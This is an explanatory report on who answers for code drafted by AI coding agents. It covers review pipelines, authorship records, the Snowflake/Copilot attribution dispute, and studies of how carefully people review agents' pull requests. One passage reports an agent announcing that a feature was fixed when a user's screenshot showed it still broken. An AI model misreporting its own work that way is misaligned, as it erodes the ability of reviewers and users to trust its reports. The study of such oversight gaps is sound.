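# Responsibility for code written jointly by people and AI

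## How code drafted by AI reaches users, and who handles it

Much of the software that companies release today is written partly by people and partly by AI tools. Whoever is responsible for such code has to answer for it when it goes wrong, for instance when a flaw exposes customers' files. Software teams faced a version of this question long before AI, since a large program has many authors and hardly anyone reads all of it. With AI tools, a developer can now describe a feature in a sentence, receive several hundred lines of code a few minutes later, and send them to customers after one colleague has approved them. Any view about who should answer for that code depends on how it reaches customers and who handles it along the way.

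### From request to running software

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store with a full history of changes. Customers end up using one version of that code, usually named "main". On most teams, developers work on a separate copy, called a branch, instead of editing main directly. They then ask the rest of the team to add their changes to it.

Code drafted by AI starts with a prompt, which is a request in ordinary language ("let customers download their invoices"), or with an issue, which is an entry in the team's task list that someone assigns to the AI tool. The tool produces a draft. The developer reads as much of it as they see fit, tries it out, and edits it or leaves it alone. They then save the result as a commit, a set of changes that the repository records with a name and a date. One or more commits go into a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to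 the shared codebase, open to review before anyone accepts it. A reviewer who opens the pull request sees the diff, which shows every line that the change adds or removes.

Opening a pull request usually starts a round of automated checks. Tests run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, while scanners search the code for patterns that often indicate a weakness. These checks are easy to repeat, but they miss problems that no test or rule covers. A colleague then reads the diff, leaves comments, and either asks for changes or approves it. After approval, someone merges the pull request into the main branch, and deployment installs the new version on the machines that serve customers. On some teams, deployment follows a merge automatically, so the reviewer is the last person who can stop the change.

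The number of people who handle AI-drafted code before it reaches users depends on settings. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) maps nine events, from the assignment of a task to deployment, and collects the published documentation on the controls at each one. Branch protection rules can block a merge until a set number of reviewers have approved it. A code-owner rule can request review from particular people whenever a change touches their part of the codebase. Other controls hold automated jobs until a person lets them run, or hold a release until a deployment reviewer approves it. An administrator chooses these settings, often months before a given change is written, and they apply to every change that follows. If no approval is required, a developer with the right permissions can merge without review.

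AI coding tools also differ in the human involvement they require before a merge. Farrag and Saber compared GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. One tool bars the agent from merging its own pull request, and another requires a person to retry the action when the agent is running in automatic mode. A third only advises a human check. Cursor's documentation describes an agent that approves a change by itself if the risk falls below a preconfigured threshold, so a recorded approval does not always mean that a person reviewed the change. Because Farrag and Saber studied documentation rather than live projects, their comparison does not show how many teams use that option.

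### How much a person sees before the code exists

"AI-written code" covers several ways of working, and they leave the developer in quite different positions.

Line completion is the closest to ordinary typing. The developer writes the start of a line, the tool proposes the rest in grey, and a keystroke accepts it. The developer has already decided what this part of the program should do and sees each suggestion, typically one or a few lines, before it enters the file. The developer must be present to accept each suggestion, but can still do so carelessly.

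In a chat, the developer describes a function or pastes in an error message and gets back a block of code, perhaps fifty lines long. They see the whole block before it enters the project, because they have to copy it over or press a button to insert it. But they didn't build it piece by piece, so they have to reconstruct the reasoning from the finished code.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and can open pull requests with little step-by-step instruction. Its user may see nothing until the work is complete. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, a dataset of pull requests by such agents, explain the technical difference from completion tools: an agent plans over many steps and has access to the project's files, its search function, its tests and its version history. They also show a real case. Someone assigned an issue to GitHub Copilot, which wrote the code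 and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent answered with a further commit and a reply. The people in that exchange contributed a task and a comment. (Not every agent can respond to review comments in this way.)

Automated pull requests predate AI agents, since bots have opened them for years to update libraries to their latest versions. These bots follow fixed rules within a narrow scope, so a reviewer knows roughly what to expect. An agent's pull request can contain anything that a colleague's could.

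Many people use agents interactively instead, checking the result of each instruction before giving the next. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This division matters for blame because many security flaws come from decisions about how to do a task. A person can reasonably ask for a login page or a file download, but the danger lies in a detail of the implementation that they never specified and may never have looked at.

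### Four parties

The committer is the person who submits a change under their own name, regardless of who or what wrote it. In the simplest case, this is the developer who prompted the tool, looked over the draft and opened the pull request. In Git, the program most teams use to track changes, the word has the narrower meaning of the identity attached to a commit when it is saved. That identity can be an agent's. In the opening scenario of Farrag and Saber's paper, an agent commits under its own name and opens the pull request itself. Such a change may have no committer in the everyday sense, only someone who assigned the task.

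The approver is the reviewer whose recorded approval lets the change be merged. Approvers usually don't see the work until it is finished. They may know the codebase better than the committer, or they may have been the only colleague available.

The agent deployer is the person or organisation that puts a coding agent to work and sets its permissions and merge rules, such as which repositories it can change, which commands it can run, and how many approvals a pull request needs. In a company, this is often a platform team, which looks after the tools that other developers use. The deployer may never see any of the changes the agent produces.

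The tool provider makes or sells the AI coding tool. It influences the code earliest, through the model's training and the product's design, and knows least about where the code ends up. Providers' terms of service generally give the customer both the rights to the output and responsibility for its correctness.

One person or company can fill several of these roles. A freelancer who runs an agent on their own project, picks its permissions and merges the result is the committer, the agent deployer and, if anyone is, the approver. A company that builds a coding agent and uses it on its own products is both tool provider and agent deployer. Anthropic and Google are in this position, and they have also published some of the most striking figures on how much code AI now writes.

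### How much new code AI writes

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the earlier figures as 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Pichai's full phrase described the code as AI-generated and approved by engineers. The figure therefore describes code that a human approved, but it does not show how long the approval took or how much the engineers changed first. It also does not distinguish developers who accepted completions one line at a time from those who handed a whole task to an agent.

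Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic filed the amendment on 2 November, ahead of its stock market listing. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) gives an earlier figure of more than 80% for May, but that figure counted code merged into the production codebase. "Contributions" may be a wider category, so the two figures don't establish a clear trend.

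Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to favor large numbers. The Anthropic figure comes from a securities filing, where a false statement can be expensive, so it is less likely to be exaggerated than a figure from a conference speech.

The share of code drafted by AI is probably lower outside the AI companies. Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, cites a January 2026 survey by Sonar, a firm that sells code-checking software. Developers who use AI every day said roughly 42% of their code was AI-generated or heavily assisted. That figure is their own estimate, and "heavily assisted" is a broad category.

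The amount of code may matter more for responsibility than the percentage. Anthropic also states in its filing, according to Europa Press, that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a colleague needed ten minutes to read one engineer's daily output in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take seven and a half hours. Either people read a smaller share of the code they approve, or they spend far more of their day reading, or software takes over some of the checking.

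There is some evidence that reading time does go up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, estimated the effect of AI tools from records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted them at different times. With coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Developers produced more code, but part of the gain was held up waiting for review. These are averages across firms, so many changes may still have been approved quickly.

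### Ana, Ben and the download feature

In an invented example, Ana is a developer at a company that stores documents for its customers. She asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets customers download their files. The agent drafts the change, and Ana edits 20 lines, none of them in the part that locates the file. The final version has 400 lines, and the other 380 are as the agent wrote them. Ana opens a pull request under her own name.

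The agent's 380 lines include a path traversal flaw. The new feature takes a file name from the customer's request, adds it to the downloads folder's address, and returns the file at that address. In a file address, two dots mean "go up one folder", so an outsider who requests a name beginning with several pairs of dots can read files elsewhere on the server, such as other customers' documents or a file of passwords. The usual protection is to work out the full address and refuse the request if it lies outside the permitted folder. This takes a few lines of code, which the agent left out. Downloading "invoice.pdf" works as it should, so testing the feature that way doesn't reveal the flaw.

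The automated tests pass because none of them tries to open a file outside the folder. Ana's colleague Ben opens the pull request and approves it four minutes later, a pace of 100 lines a minute if he read all of it. A platform team had earlier set the agent's permissions and required only one approval, so the change goes live. Later an outsider finds the flaw and uses it to copy other customers' files.

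Ana submitted the change but had not written the dangerous lines, and Ben approved it. The platform team never saw this code, but it had decided that one approval was enough. The tool provider had built the agent that wrote the code. Which of them should be held responsible for the stolen files?

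## Who wrote it: authorship and how much AI code developers keep

At Ana's company, the coding agent wrote the code that let the outsider in, since it produced the lines that open the file. But when a programmer working alone writes code, they produce the text, decide what it should do, put a name to it and acquire the copyright. With a coding agent, no single party does all of these things, and some of them are done by nobody.

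### Four senses of authorship

In an invented example, the agent wrote all but 20 of the 400 lines, so it is easy to settle who produced the text. Counting lines doesn't settle who is behind the path traversal flaw, because the flaw is a missing check. The agent wrote the line that opens the file, but nobody wrote the few lines that should have come before it, and in that sense Ana left them out too.

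Who decided what the code should do is a separate question from who wrote it. Ana asked for the download feature, but nobody at the company decided that it should accept any file name without checking it. The agent drafted it that way, and no one noticed that there was a decision to make.

Careful users of coding agents try to keep decisions for themselves. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the published accounts of four well-known engineers who adopted agents early, in 2025. All four set out the purpose and constraints before delegating anything. They let the agent draft specifications or suggest alternatives, but made the decisions about architecture and technology themselves. When Ververs and colleagues surveyed a wider group of developers in 2026, people were still accountable, though agents were doing much more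 of the work. They call the study exploratory and don't generalise from it statistically. The decisions the four engineers kept are large ones. Whether to check a file name against a folder is too small a choice to appear in an architecture plan, so a developer could copy their habits faithfully and still leave it to the agent.

The record lists Ana as the author. Unless the tool added a note, a colleague who reads the history a year later won't learn that an agent was involved. The record also lists Ben as the approver, but nobody would call him an author.

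US copyright law recognises only human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose owner had listed an AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to be its author, although creative text that the person writes or edits can still qualify. On that view, the agent's 380 lines probably have no legal author. Ana's 20 lines may have one if they are creative enough, but she wrote them as an employee, so the law treats her company as the author. Copyright decides who may stop others from copying the code, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible for the stolen files.

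### Accepting a suggestion and keeping it

The agent's 95% share of the code in the example is an assumption. In real projects, the share depends a lot on when someone measures it.

The first figures to circulate were acceptance rates. GitHub reported in 2023 that users of Copilot, then mainly a line-completion tool, accepted nearly 30% of the suggestions it displayed. This rate is a poor guide to who wrote the finished file, because accepted suggestions don't always stay in it. A developer might accept five lines because the first two are useful and then delete the other three, or accept a suggestion simply to read it properly in the file. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub also checked whether accepted text was still in the file some minutes later. They found that the acceptance rate matched developers' own sense of their productivity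 better than the measures of persistence did, which makes it a decent guide to whether people found the tool helpful.

A better method is to compare what the AI tool produced with what the developer committed. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *SWE-chat*. The Stanford team collected sessions from public repositories whose developers had installed Entire.io's logging tool and chosen to publish the logs. The tool stores the user's prompts and the agent's answers and file edits, and links each session to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version of the dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 prompts. To track the agent's lines, the researchers replayed its edits in order, tagged each line as the agent's or as already present, and compared the result with the file the developer committed.

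In 41.1% of the sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. In another 33.9% the person and the agent both wrote some of the committed code. In the remaining 25.0% the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining existing code or looking for a bug. Agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average, but in most sessions they wrote either nearly all of the lines or almost none. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in the most recent months. Ana's change, with 95% of its lines from the agent, would fall into the group where both contributed.

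Of the lines agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit. The table shows what happened to the rest. Its last row is 100% minus the sum of the published figures.

| What became of the agent's lines | All sessions with agent-written code | Mixed sessions | Sessions at least 99% agent-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reached a commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The agent overwrote them first | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
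| A person deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| A person rewrote them | about 3% | about 3% | about 2% |

People threw away roughly ten times as much of the agents' code as they edited by hand, but they also had the agents fix code for them. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. (An AI model assigned these labels, so the figure is approximate.) When the agent then rewrites its code, the new lines count as the agent's again. A developer could spend an afternoon making an agent redo a function until it was right and be credited with none of the lines, despite having done a great deal to decide what the code should do.

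Correction also depended on the users, because Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. If a user didn't notice that the agent had settled a question on its own, the agent was unlikely to bring it up.

The sample is unusual because it contains people who try new open-source tools early and don't mind publishing their sessions, and it leaves out companies' private code. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire.io's own repository. Sessions in which the user abandons all the agent's work produce no commit and never enter the dataset, so the true share of lines that reach a commit is probably lower than 59.4%. The breakdown also covers only the 47.7% of sessions whose lines the researchers could match unambiguously to a commit. The 59.4% figure could be too low if developers deleted the agent's lines and put the same idea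 back in another form, but this error turned out to be small. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 had not reappeared in the commit at all.

The same measure was 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026. Agents may have improved a lot over the summer, but part of the rise may come from different people using different tools. The number of repositories more than tripled between the two releases, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

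### Better code or less reading

Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9% in mixed sessions. Perhaps the code was better, since people may hand over a whole task when they know the agent handles that kind of task well. Or perhaps they read less of the code and so missed bad lines they would have deleted. Baumann and colleagues mention both explanations and say that they can't tell from the figure which is right.

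Users pushed back about as often in the fully agent-written sessions as in the others, which is slight evidence that they were paying attention. But a person can push back without opening the code. In one example from the dataset, the agent announces that it has fixed a feature, and the user sends a screenshot showing that it is still broken. That kind of attention would miss Ana's flaw, because her download button works. The commits from fully agent-written sessions also had more security findings per line, which could be because users read less of the code or because the tasks were riskier.

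Both explanations are probably true of some sessions. A high retention rate doesn't show that someone checked the code. The 59.4% figure also doesn't measure what happens after the commit, when a reviewer may ask for changes or a colleague may replace the whole feature a month later.

### What Git records

Someone investigating a flaw usually starts with the Git history. Hardly any company replays an agent's edits line by line after an incident.

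Git stores two identities with every commit. The author field is for whoever wrote the change, and the committer field is for whoever saved it in its present form. The two usually match, but if a project's maintainer applies a patch that someone else sent by email, for example, the sender is listed as the author and the maintainer as the committer. By default, Git takes the name and email address from the settings on the user's computer and doesn't check them. A developer can sign a commit cryptographically, which proves that they hold a certain key but not that they wrote the code. Each field holds only one identity, so neither can record that Ana wrote 5% of a change and an agent wrote 95%.

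Developers credit anyone besides the main author in lines at the end of the commit message. "Co-authored-by" adds another author, whose name GitHub displays next to the main author's. "Assisted-by" is for a tool that helped, and the Linux kernel project asks contributors to use it for AI. Some tools add these lines automatically, but they are ordinary text that a developer can delete or leave out. Each credit also applies to the whole commit, so crediting Claude is equally accurate whether Claude wrote 380 lines of code or renamed one variable.

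When an agent commits under its own name, its work is easy to find, but the name doesn't identify the person who assigned the task. Session logs like those behind *SWE-chat* record authorship line by line and preserve what the user asked for. But they exist only where a developer has turned them on, and if that developer pastes in a function from another chatbot, the log will probably record it as human work.

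Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how much an investigator misses by relying on only one of these traces. They searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of evidence: accounts that belong to an agent, telltale text in commit messages, tool names attached to a developer's name in the author field, and configuration files for a team's AI tool in the repository. In the data up to October 2025, they found 28,154 commits through Claude Code's own account, which was 3.3% of the 850,157 they found when they also searched the text of commit messages.

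Even the larger number is a minimum, because none of these methods can detect a commit with no trace of AI use. Khosravani and Mockus labelled 495 examples by hand to test their detection patterns. That test shows how often a match is correct, but not how many commits the patterns missed.

Each kind of trace also favours certain tools. Aider, a command-line coding tool, had left only four configuration files in the whole collection, yet the author field led to 355 developers and 25,215 commits. Khosravani and Mockus found a similar gap on a larger scale when they compared their commits with AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests. OpenAI's Codex was the most active agent in the pull requests but hardly appeared in the commits, and the reverse was true of Claude Code. Counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the Claude Code adopters found in the commits. The pull requests mostly added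 new features, while the commits were mostly maintenance. General claims about what AI writes may therefore apply only to code identified by one kind of trace.

### The Snowflake dispute

In August 2026 several companies argued in public about what one of these labels meant. Snowflake, which sells cloud data services, keeps the code for one of its connectors in a public repository. Whenever someone opened an issue there, a script inserted the issue's title directly into a command. Anyone could therefore make Snowflake's automation run commands of their choosing by opening an issue with a specially written title. Red Agent, an AI tool made by the security company Wiz, found the flaw and used it to obtain a working login to Snowflake's internal task tracker. Wiz reported this on 23 June, and Snowflake fixed the script the same day.

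The argument began on 17 August, when Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira*, blamed the flaw on GitHub's Copilot Autofix, an AI tool that proposes fixes for security alerts. The vulnerable script had entered the main branch on 18 June in a commit that listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author. Nagli concluded that an AI fix had replaced a safe way of handling the title with an unsafe one.

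That account lasted about eight hours, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*. A reporter at The Hacker News, another news site, opened the individual commits in the pull request and found that the one with Copilot's name on it changed a different file. The unsafe script came from a commit dated 25 August 2025, under a Snowflake engineer's name. The mix-up came from squashing, a common way of merging that combines all of a pull request's commits into one. The combined message included the co-author line from one small commit, so Copilot appeared to have co-written everything, including work that was ten months old.

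GitHub said after an internal review that a human had written the flawed code and that Copilot Autofix had neither contributed to it nor reviewed it. Wiz revised its post the same evening to say that Copilot was a co-author that had checked the pull request without noticing the problem, and that "It's unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, accepts that Copilot didn't create the vulnerable lines but maintains that a GitHub scanner examined them and missed the flaw. He adds, "Just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough."

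Wiz and GitHub might both be right about the review, although The Next Web holds that they can't be. GitHub's denial is about Copilot Autofix, while Luttwak's statement to ITPro is about the scanner in GitHub Advanced Security, which could have run without Autofix doing anything. Only GitHub has the logs that would settle the question. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the answer, since Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub.

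The co-author line was accurate, since Copilot had taken part in the pull request, but it was a mistake to read it as showing who wrote particular lines of code. One reporter could correct the mistake within hours because the separate commits were still publicly available. Someone with only the main branch's history would have seen a single commit with several names and no way to tell who had done what.

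The correction also leaves open whether AI helped write the script. The older commit shows which engineer submitted it, but not how that engineer came up with it, and by August 2025 many engineers were using completion tools and chatbots. GitHub can presumably search the logs of its own products, but it is hard to see how it could rule out a few lines pasted from another company's tool.

### AI text with no label

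Blaming an AI tool for code a person wrote drew news coverage. The opposite error, recording AI-written code in the version history under a person's name alone, is probably far more common and is almost never discovered.

The best evidence that AI-written commits go unlabelled is indirect. In data up to December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects, but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. They also found configuration files for two AI code editors, Cursor (28,909 projects) and Windsurf (3,601), but no commits identifiable as the work of either. A configuration file shows only that somebody set the tool up, so these numbers can't be used to count unlabelled commits. Still, it is hard to believe that none of the almost 29,000 projects with instructions for Cursor ever committed code it wrote.

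Few of these developers were hiding their use of AI. Developers who use a completion tool commit the file under their own name, as they always have. The programming service Replit, however, automatically adds "Generated by Replit" to the commit message, and Khosravani and Mockus found 385,668 commits with that phrase. Whether AI shows up in a project's history thus depends much more on the product's default settings than on how much of the code the AI wrote.

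AI code is hard to compare with human code because the group labelled as AI contains commits in which the tool did very little, and the supposedly human group contains an unknown amount of AI text. If AI code had more flaws, this mixing would tend to make the difference look smaller than it is.

This is an equal problem for any rule that assigns responsibility by the name on the record. If Ana had got the same code from a chatbot and pasted it into the file herself, the flaw, Ben's four minutes and the stolen documents would all be the same, but the history would show her as the sole author. Under such a rule she would then carry all of the blame, whereas in the original case she could share it with the agent if the agent had signed the commit, even though she behaved no better in one case than in the other. Developers would also quickly learn to credit the agent for everything where that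 excused them, and to delete the credit line where it brought suspicion.

### What authorship can settle

Knowing who wrote the code is still useful after an incident. If the agent wrote the vulnerable lines, the same check may be missing from everything else it has written for the company, and somebody should review that code. The tool provider also has something to fix. If Ana wrote the lines, talking to her and searching her recent work might be enough.

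A session log can also change how Ana's conduct looks. It might show that she asked the agent to make sure customers could reach only their own files, and that it told her it had done so. Or it might show that the agent warned her about file names and she told it to continue. The 380 lines could be identical in both cases, but most people would judge her much more harshly if she had ignored a warning.

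Knowing that an agent wrote some code doesn't establish that the agent's maker should answer for it. In an interview published as *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, Zorz (2026) asked Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president of product management at GitHub, whose incident it is when an AI-generated patch closes one weakness and opens another. Zorz asked whether it belongs to the developer who merged the patch, the security team that switched the feature on, or GitHub. Nobody doubts that the AI wrote the patch. Oliveira answered that "GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes we suggest" and that customers decide what gets merged. He divided responsibility by what each side controls and hardly relied on authorship. That division is convenient for GitHub, and it leaves open who bears the loss when GitHub suggests a bad fix and a customer merges it carelessly. But it is still the right kind of answer,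 because it gives reasons for holding somebody responsible that don't depend on who wrote the code.

Programmers have long released code they didn't write, including libraries by strangers, functions by former colleagues, and snippets from internet forums. If a borrowed library leaks customers' files, the company that used it can't reasonably shift responsibility to the volunteer who wrote it.

Ana's share of the blame depends less on the 5% of the download feature she wrote than on what she could have noticed and what her colleagues were entitled to assume when they saw her name on the pull request. The same is true of Ben, who wrote none of the feature and spent four minutes on it.

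## Review or rubber stamp: how AI-written changes get approved

Ben approved Ana's 400 lines in four minutes. He might have gone straight to the code that opens the file, knowing the risk was there, and still not noticed that the check was missing. He might have skimmed the whole diff, or never opened it. The record looks the same in every case, with Ben's name, the word "approved" and a time.

### A test for a real review

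Rubber-stamping means approving a change without the scrutiny that could have led to its rejection. One way to tell whether a review was real is to ask whether the reviewer could and would have stopped the change if it had been bad.

Whether a reviewer could have stopped a flaw depends on their knowledge, time and authority. A reviewer who has never heard of path traversal couldn't have stopped Ana's flaw, and neither could one whose objections the team routinely ignores. Whether a reviewer would have stopped it depends on their attention and willingness. Ben may understand path traversal and still approve whatever Ana sends him, because her work is usually good and he has his own to finish.

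The test is whether the reviewer would have caught a bad change, even when the actual change is fine. Approving code without reading it is therefore rubber-stamping even if the code is harmless, but missing a subtle flaw after a close reading is not. The answer also depends on the kind of fault, and many reviews are meaningful checks for some faults but rubber stamps for others. Ben would probably have noticed if the new feature deleted each file after the download, but a missing check is much harder to see.

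Researchers can rarely apply this test to ordinary projects, because it requires knowing how a reviewer would have handled a change that nobody submitted. Instead, they rely on weak substitutes from the project's record, mostly comments, speed and approvals.

It's hard to tell from comments, approval times or approval rates how carefully someone reviewed a change. A reviewer may read every line and leave no comment because nothing is wrong, or object to a variable name without having thought about security. The time between opening a pull request and approving it can include lunch, meetings and sleep. Ben's approval after four minutes shows that he read for at most four minutes, but if he had taken four hours, nobody could say how much of that time he spent reading. A high approval rate could result from careless reviewing or from careful reviewing of good code.

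### What reviewers caught before AI

Code review fell well short of careful inspection long before coding agents existed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) note that research on human-written code describes few reviewers, brief discussions and quick approvals.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Beller and colleagues that classified the changes developers made to their code during review. Most changes made the code easier to maintain, for instance by improving its structure or documentation, and few fixed defects. Khojah and colleagues report that only about 15% altered what the program did, though Beller and colleagues put the share nearer a quarter in their own summary.

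Careful review can still produce a low share of defect fixes, because good authors leave few defects to find. Fixing one security flaw can also matter more than improving a dozen names. Teams also use review to spread knowledge of the codebase and to train new colleagues. But a human reviewer in 2019 might have missed Ana's flaw too. The useful comparison is between agents' code and human code that gets the same ordinary, imperfect review.

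### How many agent pull requests get a human review

Duma and colleagues made that comparison with AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests, using repositories that at least 100 GitHub users had bookmarked. Overall, 61% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. But in the repositories where the dataset also contained human pull requests, the share without a recorded review was lower for agents (29%) than for humans (35%).

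The table shows their counts converted to shares of all pull requests in each group. "Shared repositories" are those with both agent and human pull requests in the data.

| Who left a review | Agent pull requests, all repositories (33,596) | Agent pull requests, shared repositories (9,616) | Human pull requests, shared repositories (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
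| Humans only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Humans and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Most of the unreviewed pull requests behind the 61% figure come from repositories outside the shared group. These repositories received 23,980 of the 33,596 agent pull requests, and 17,840 of those (74%) had no review. Duma and colleagues don't explain why review is so much rarer there, but many of these repositories may each belong to one person with nobody to ask for a review.

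In the shared repositories, at least one human took part in reviewing 2,896 of the 9,616 agent pull requests (30%) and 1,718 of the 5,574 human ones (31%). The 61% is still a fair description of how much agent code in public repositories gets no visible review, but it isn't evidence that the same team treats an agent's work more casually than a colleague's.

The form of the review differed much more. Human-only review was almost three times as common for human pull requests as for agent ones. People addressed about 26% of their comments on agent pull requests to an AI tool, for example to tell it to fix a failed style check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A person could write such a comment after reading the code closely and finding a bug, or after seeing only that a test had failed. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by their wording, so they couldn't distinguish these cases.

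They counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because the data did not show silent approvals. Ben's approval would therefore have counted as human review if he had typed "LGTM" ("looks good to me") without reading anything, but not if he had read all 400 lines carefully and clicked "approve" without commenting. The counts also include pull requests that nobody merged, so an unreviewed change did not necessarily reach the main branch.

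### The developer who ran the agent

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests but over a longer period, using the histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human pull requests.

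Developers seem to have been selective about what they merged without review. Among projects that skipped some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human changes were between 8% and 14% for all types. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide by perceived risk. That is sensible up to a point, but a refactoring can accidentally remove a security check.

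The fall to 12% is less reassuring because Agarwal and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed even when the only person in the discussion was the one who had opened it. On average across projects, that was the case for 40.1% of agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. Only 4.6% of the agent pull requests had a single reviewer other than the person who opened them, compared with 18.7% of the human ones.

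Whether independent review has become more or less common therefore depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. If the agent is the author, Ana was the first independent reader of its code and Ben was the second, but if the agent is a tool, Ana was checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both views defensible and show that they lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

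The counterfactual test makes the label less important. Ana could have read the agent's 380 lines and rejected them, so her check might have been a real review. But she also wrote the request, and if it hadn't occurred to her that a customer might ask for someone else's file, she was unlikely to check that the code prevented it. A second reader adds most when they bring something the first one lacked, and Ben might have thought of that case because he hadn't written the request.

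### Reviewers who see a lot of agent code

A person who reviews agents' work every week may start to read it differently. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. It split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and compared them, using 11,429 reviews from about seven months in 2025.

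The reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. These rates are low partly because many reviews contain only a comment, with no approval or request for changes. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so people weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The typical agent pull request stayed about the same size. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up analysis, found that approval still rises with a reviewer's experience after adjusting for the size of each change.

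Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become used to agents' code and checked it less carefully. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that if reviewers had only learned that agents were reliable, they would have approved more but kept inspecting as deeply.

That inference seems weak. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on and more reason to approve, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone read as carefully as before. It can also be reasonable to check a reliable colleague's work less closely. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, although all the agents received updates that year. Without one, the data fit the explanation that reviewers became less careful about as well as the explanation that the agents became more competent.

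Waiting time can be a misleading measure of how carefully people review. In the same study, the typical review arrived 3.9 hours after the pull request opened in the earlier half and 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suspect that the later pull requests waited in a longer queue and that reviewers read them less actively once they reached them. This is plausible, but the timestamps don't show when anyone was reading.

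Agarwal and colleagues present their result, that fewer agent changes go unreviewed, as the opposite of this one, but both could easily be true. If a team starts requiring a review for every change without adding reviewers, more changes will get a review and each will get less attention.

### What merge rates reveal

A rejection is better evidence of real review than an approval, because it shows that somebody was able and willing to stop at least one change. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with the same number of human pull requests from the same developers and projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones.

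Reviewers rejected agent work somewhat more often than human work, but the reasons they gave mostly had little to do with faults in the code. For instance, someone had found another solution, or the pull request was too big. A reviewer who rejects a change for its size might still approve a small one with a security flaw.

Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code and 58.5% of those written by people went in without revision. A change may have gone unrevised because it was good or because nobody read it carefully. Nearly half of the revisions to Claude Code's pull requests fixed bugs, so somebody did find problems before the merge, by reading the code or by running it. The data come from the tool's first two months, and Watanabe and colleagues could include only pull requests that carried its "Generated with Claude Code" label.

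Later studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are accepted more or less often than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues list some that found lower acceptance rates and others that found higher ones for particular agents, though many of the studies use the same dataset.

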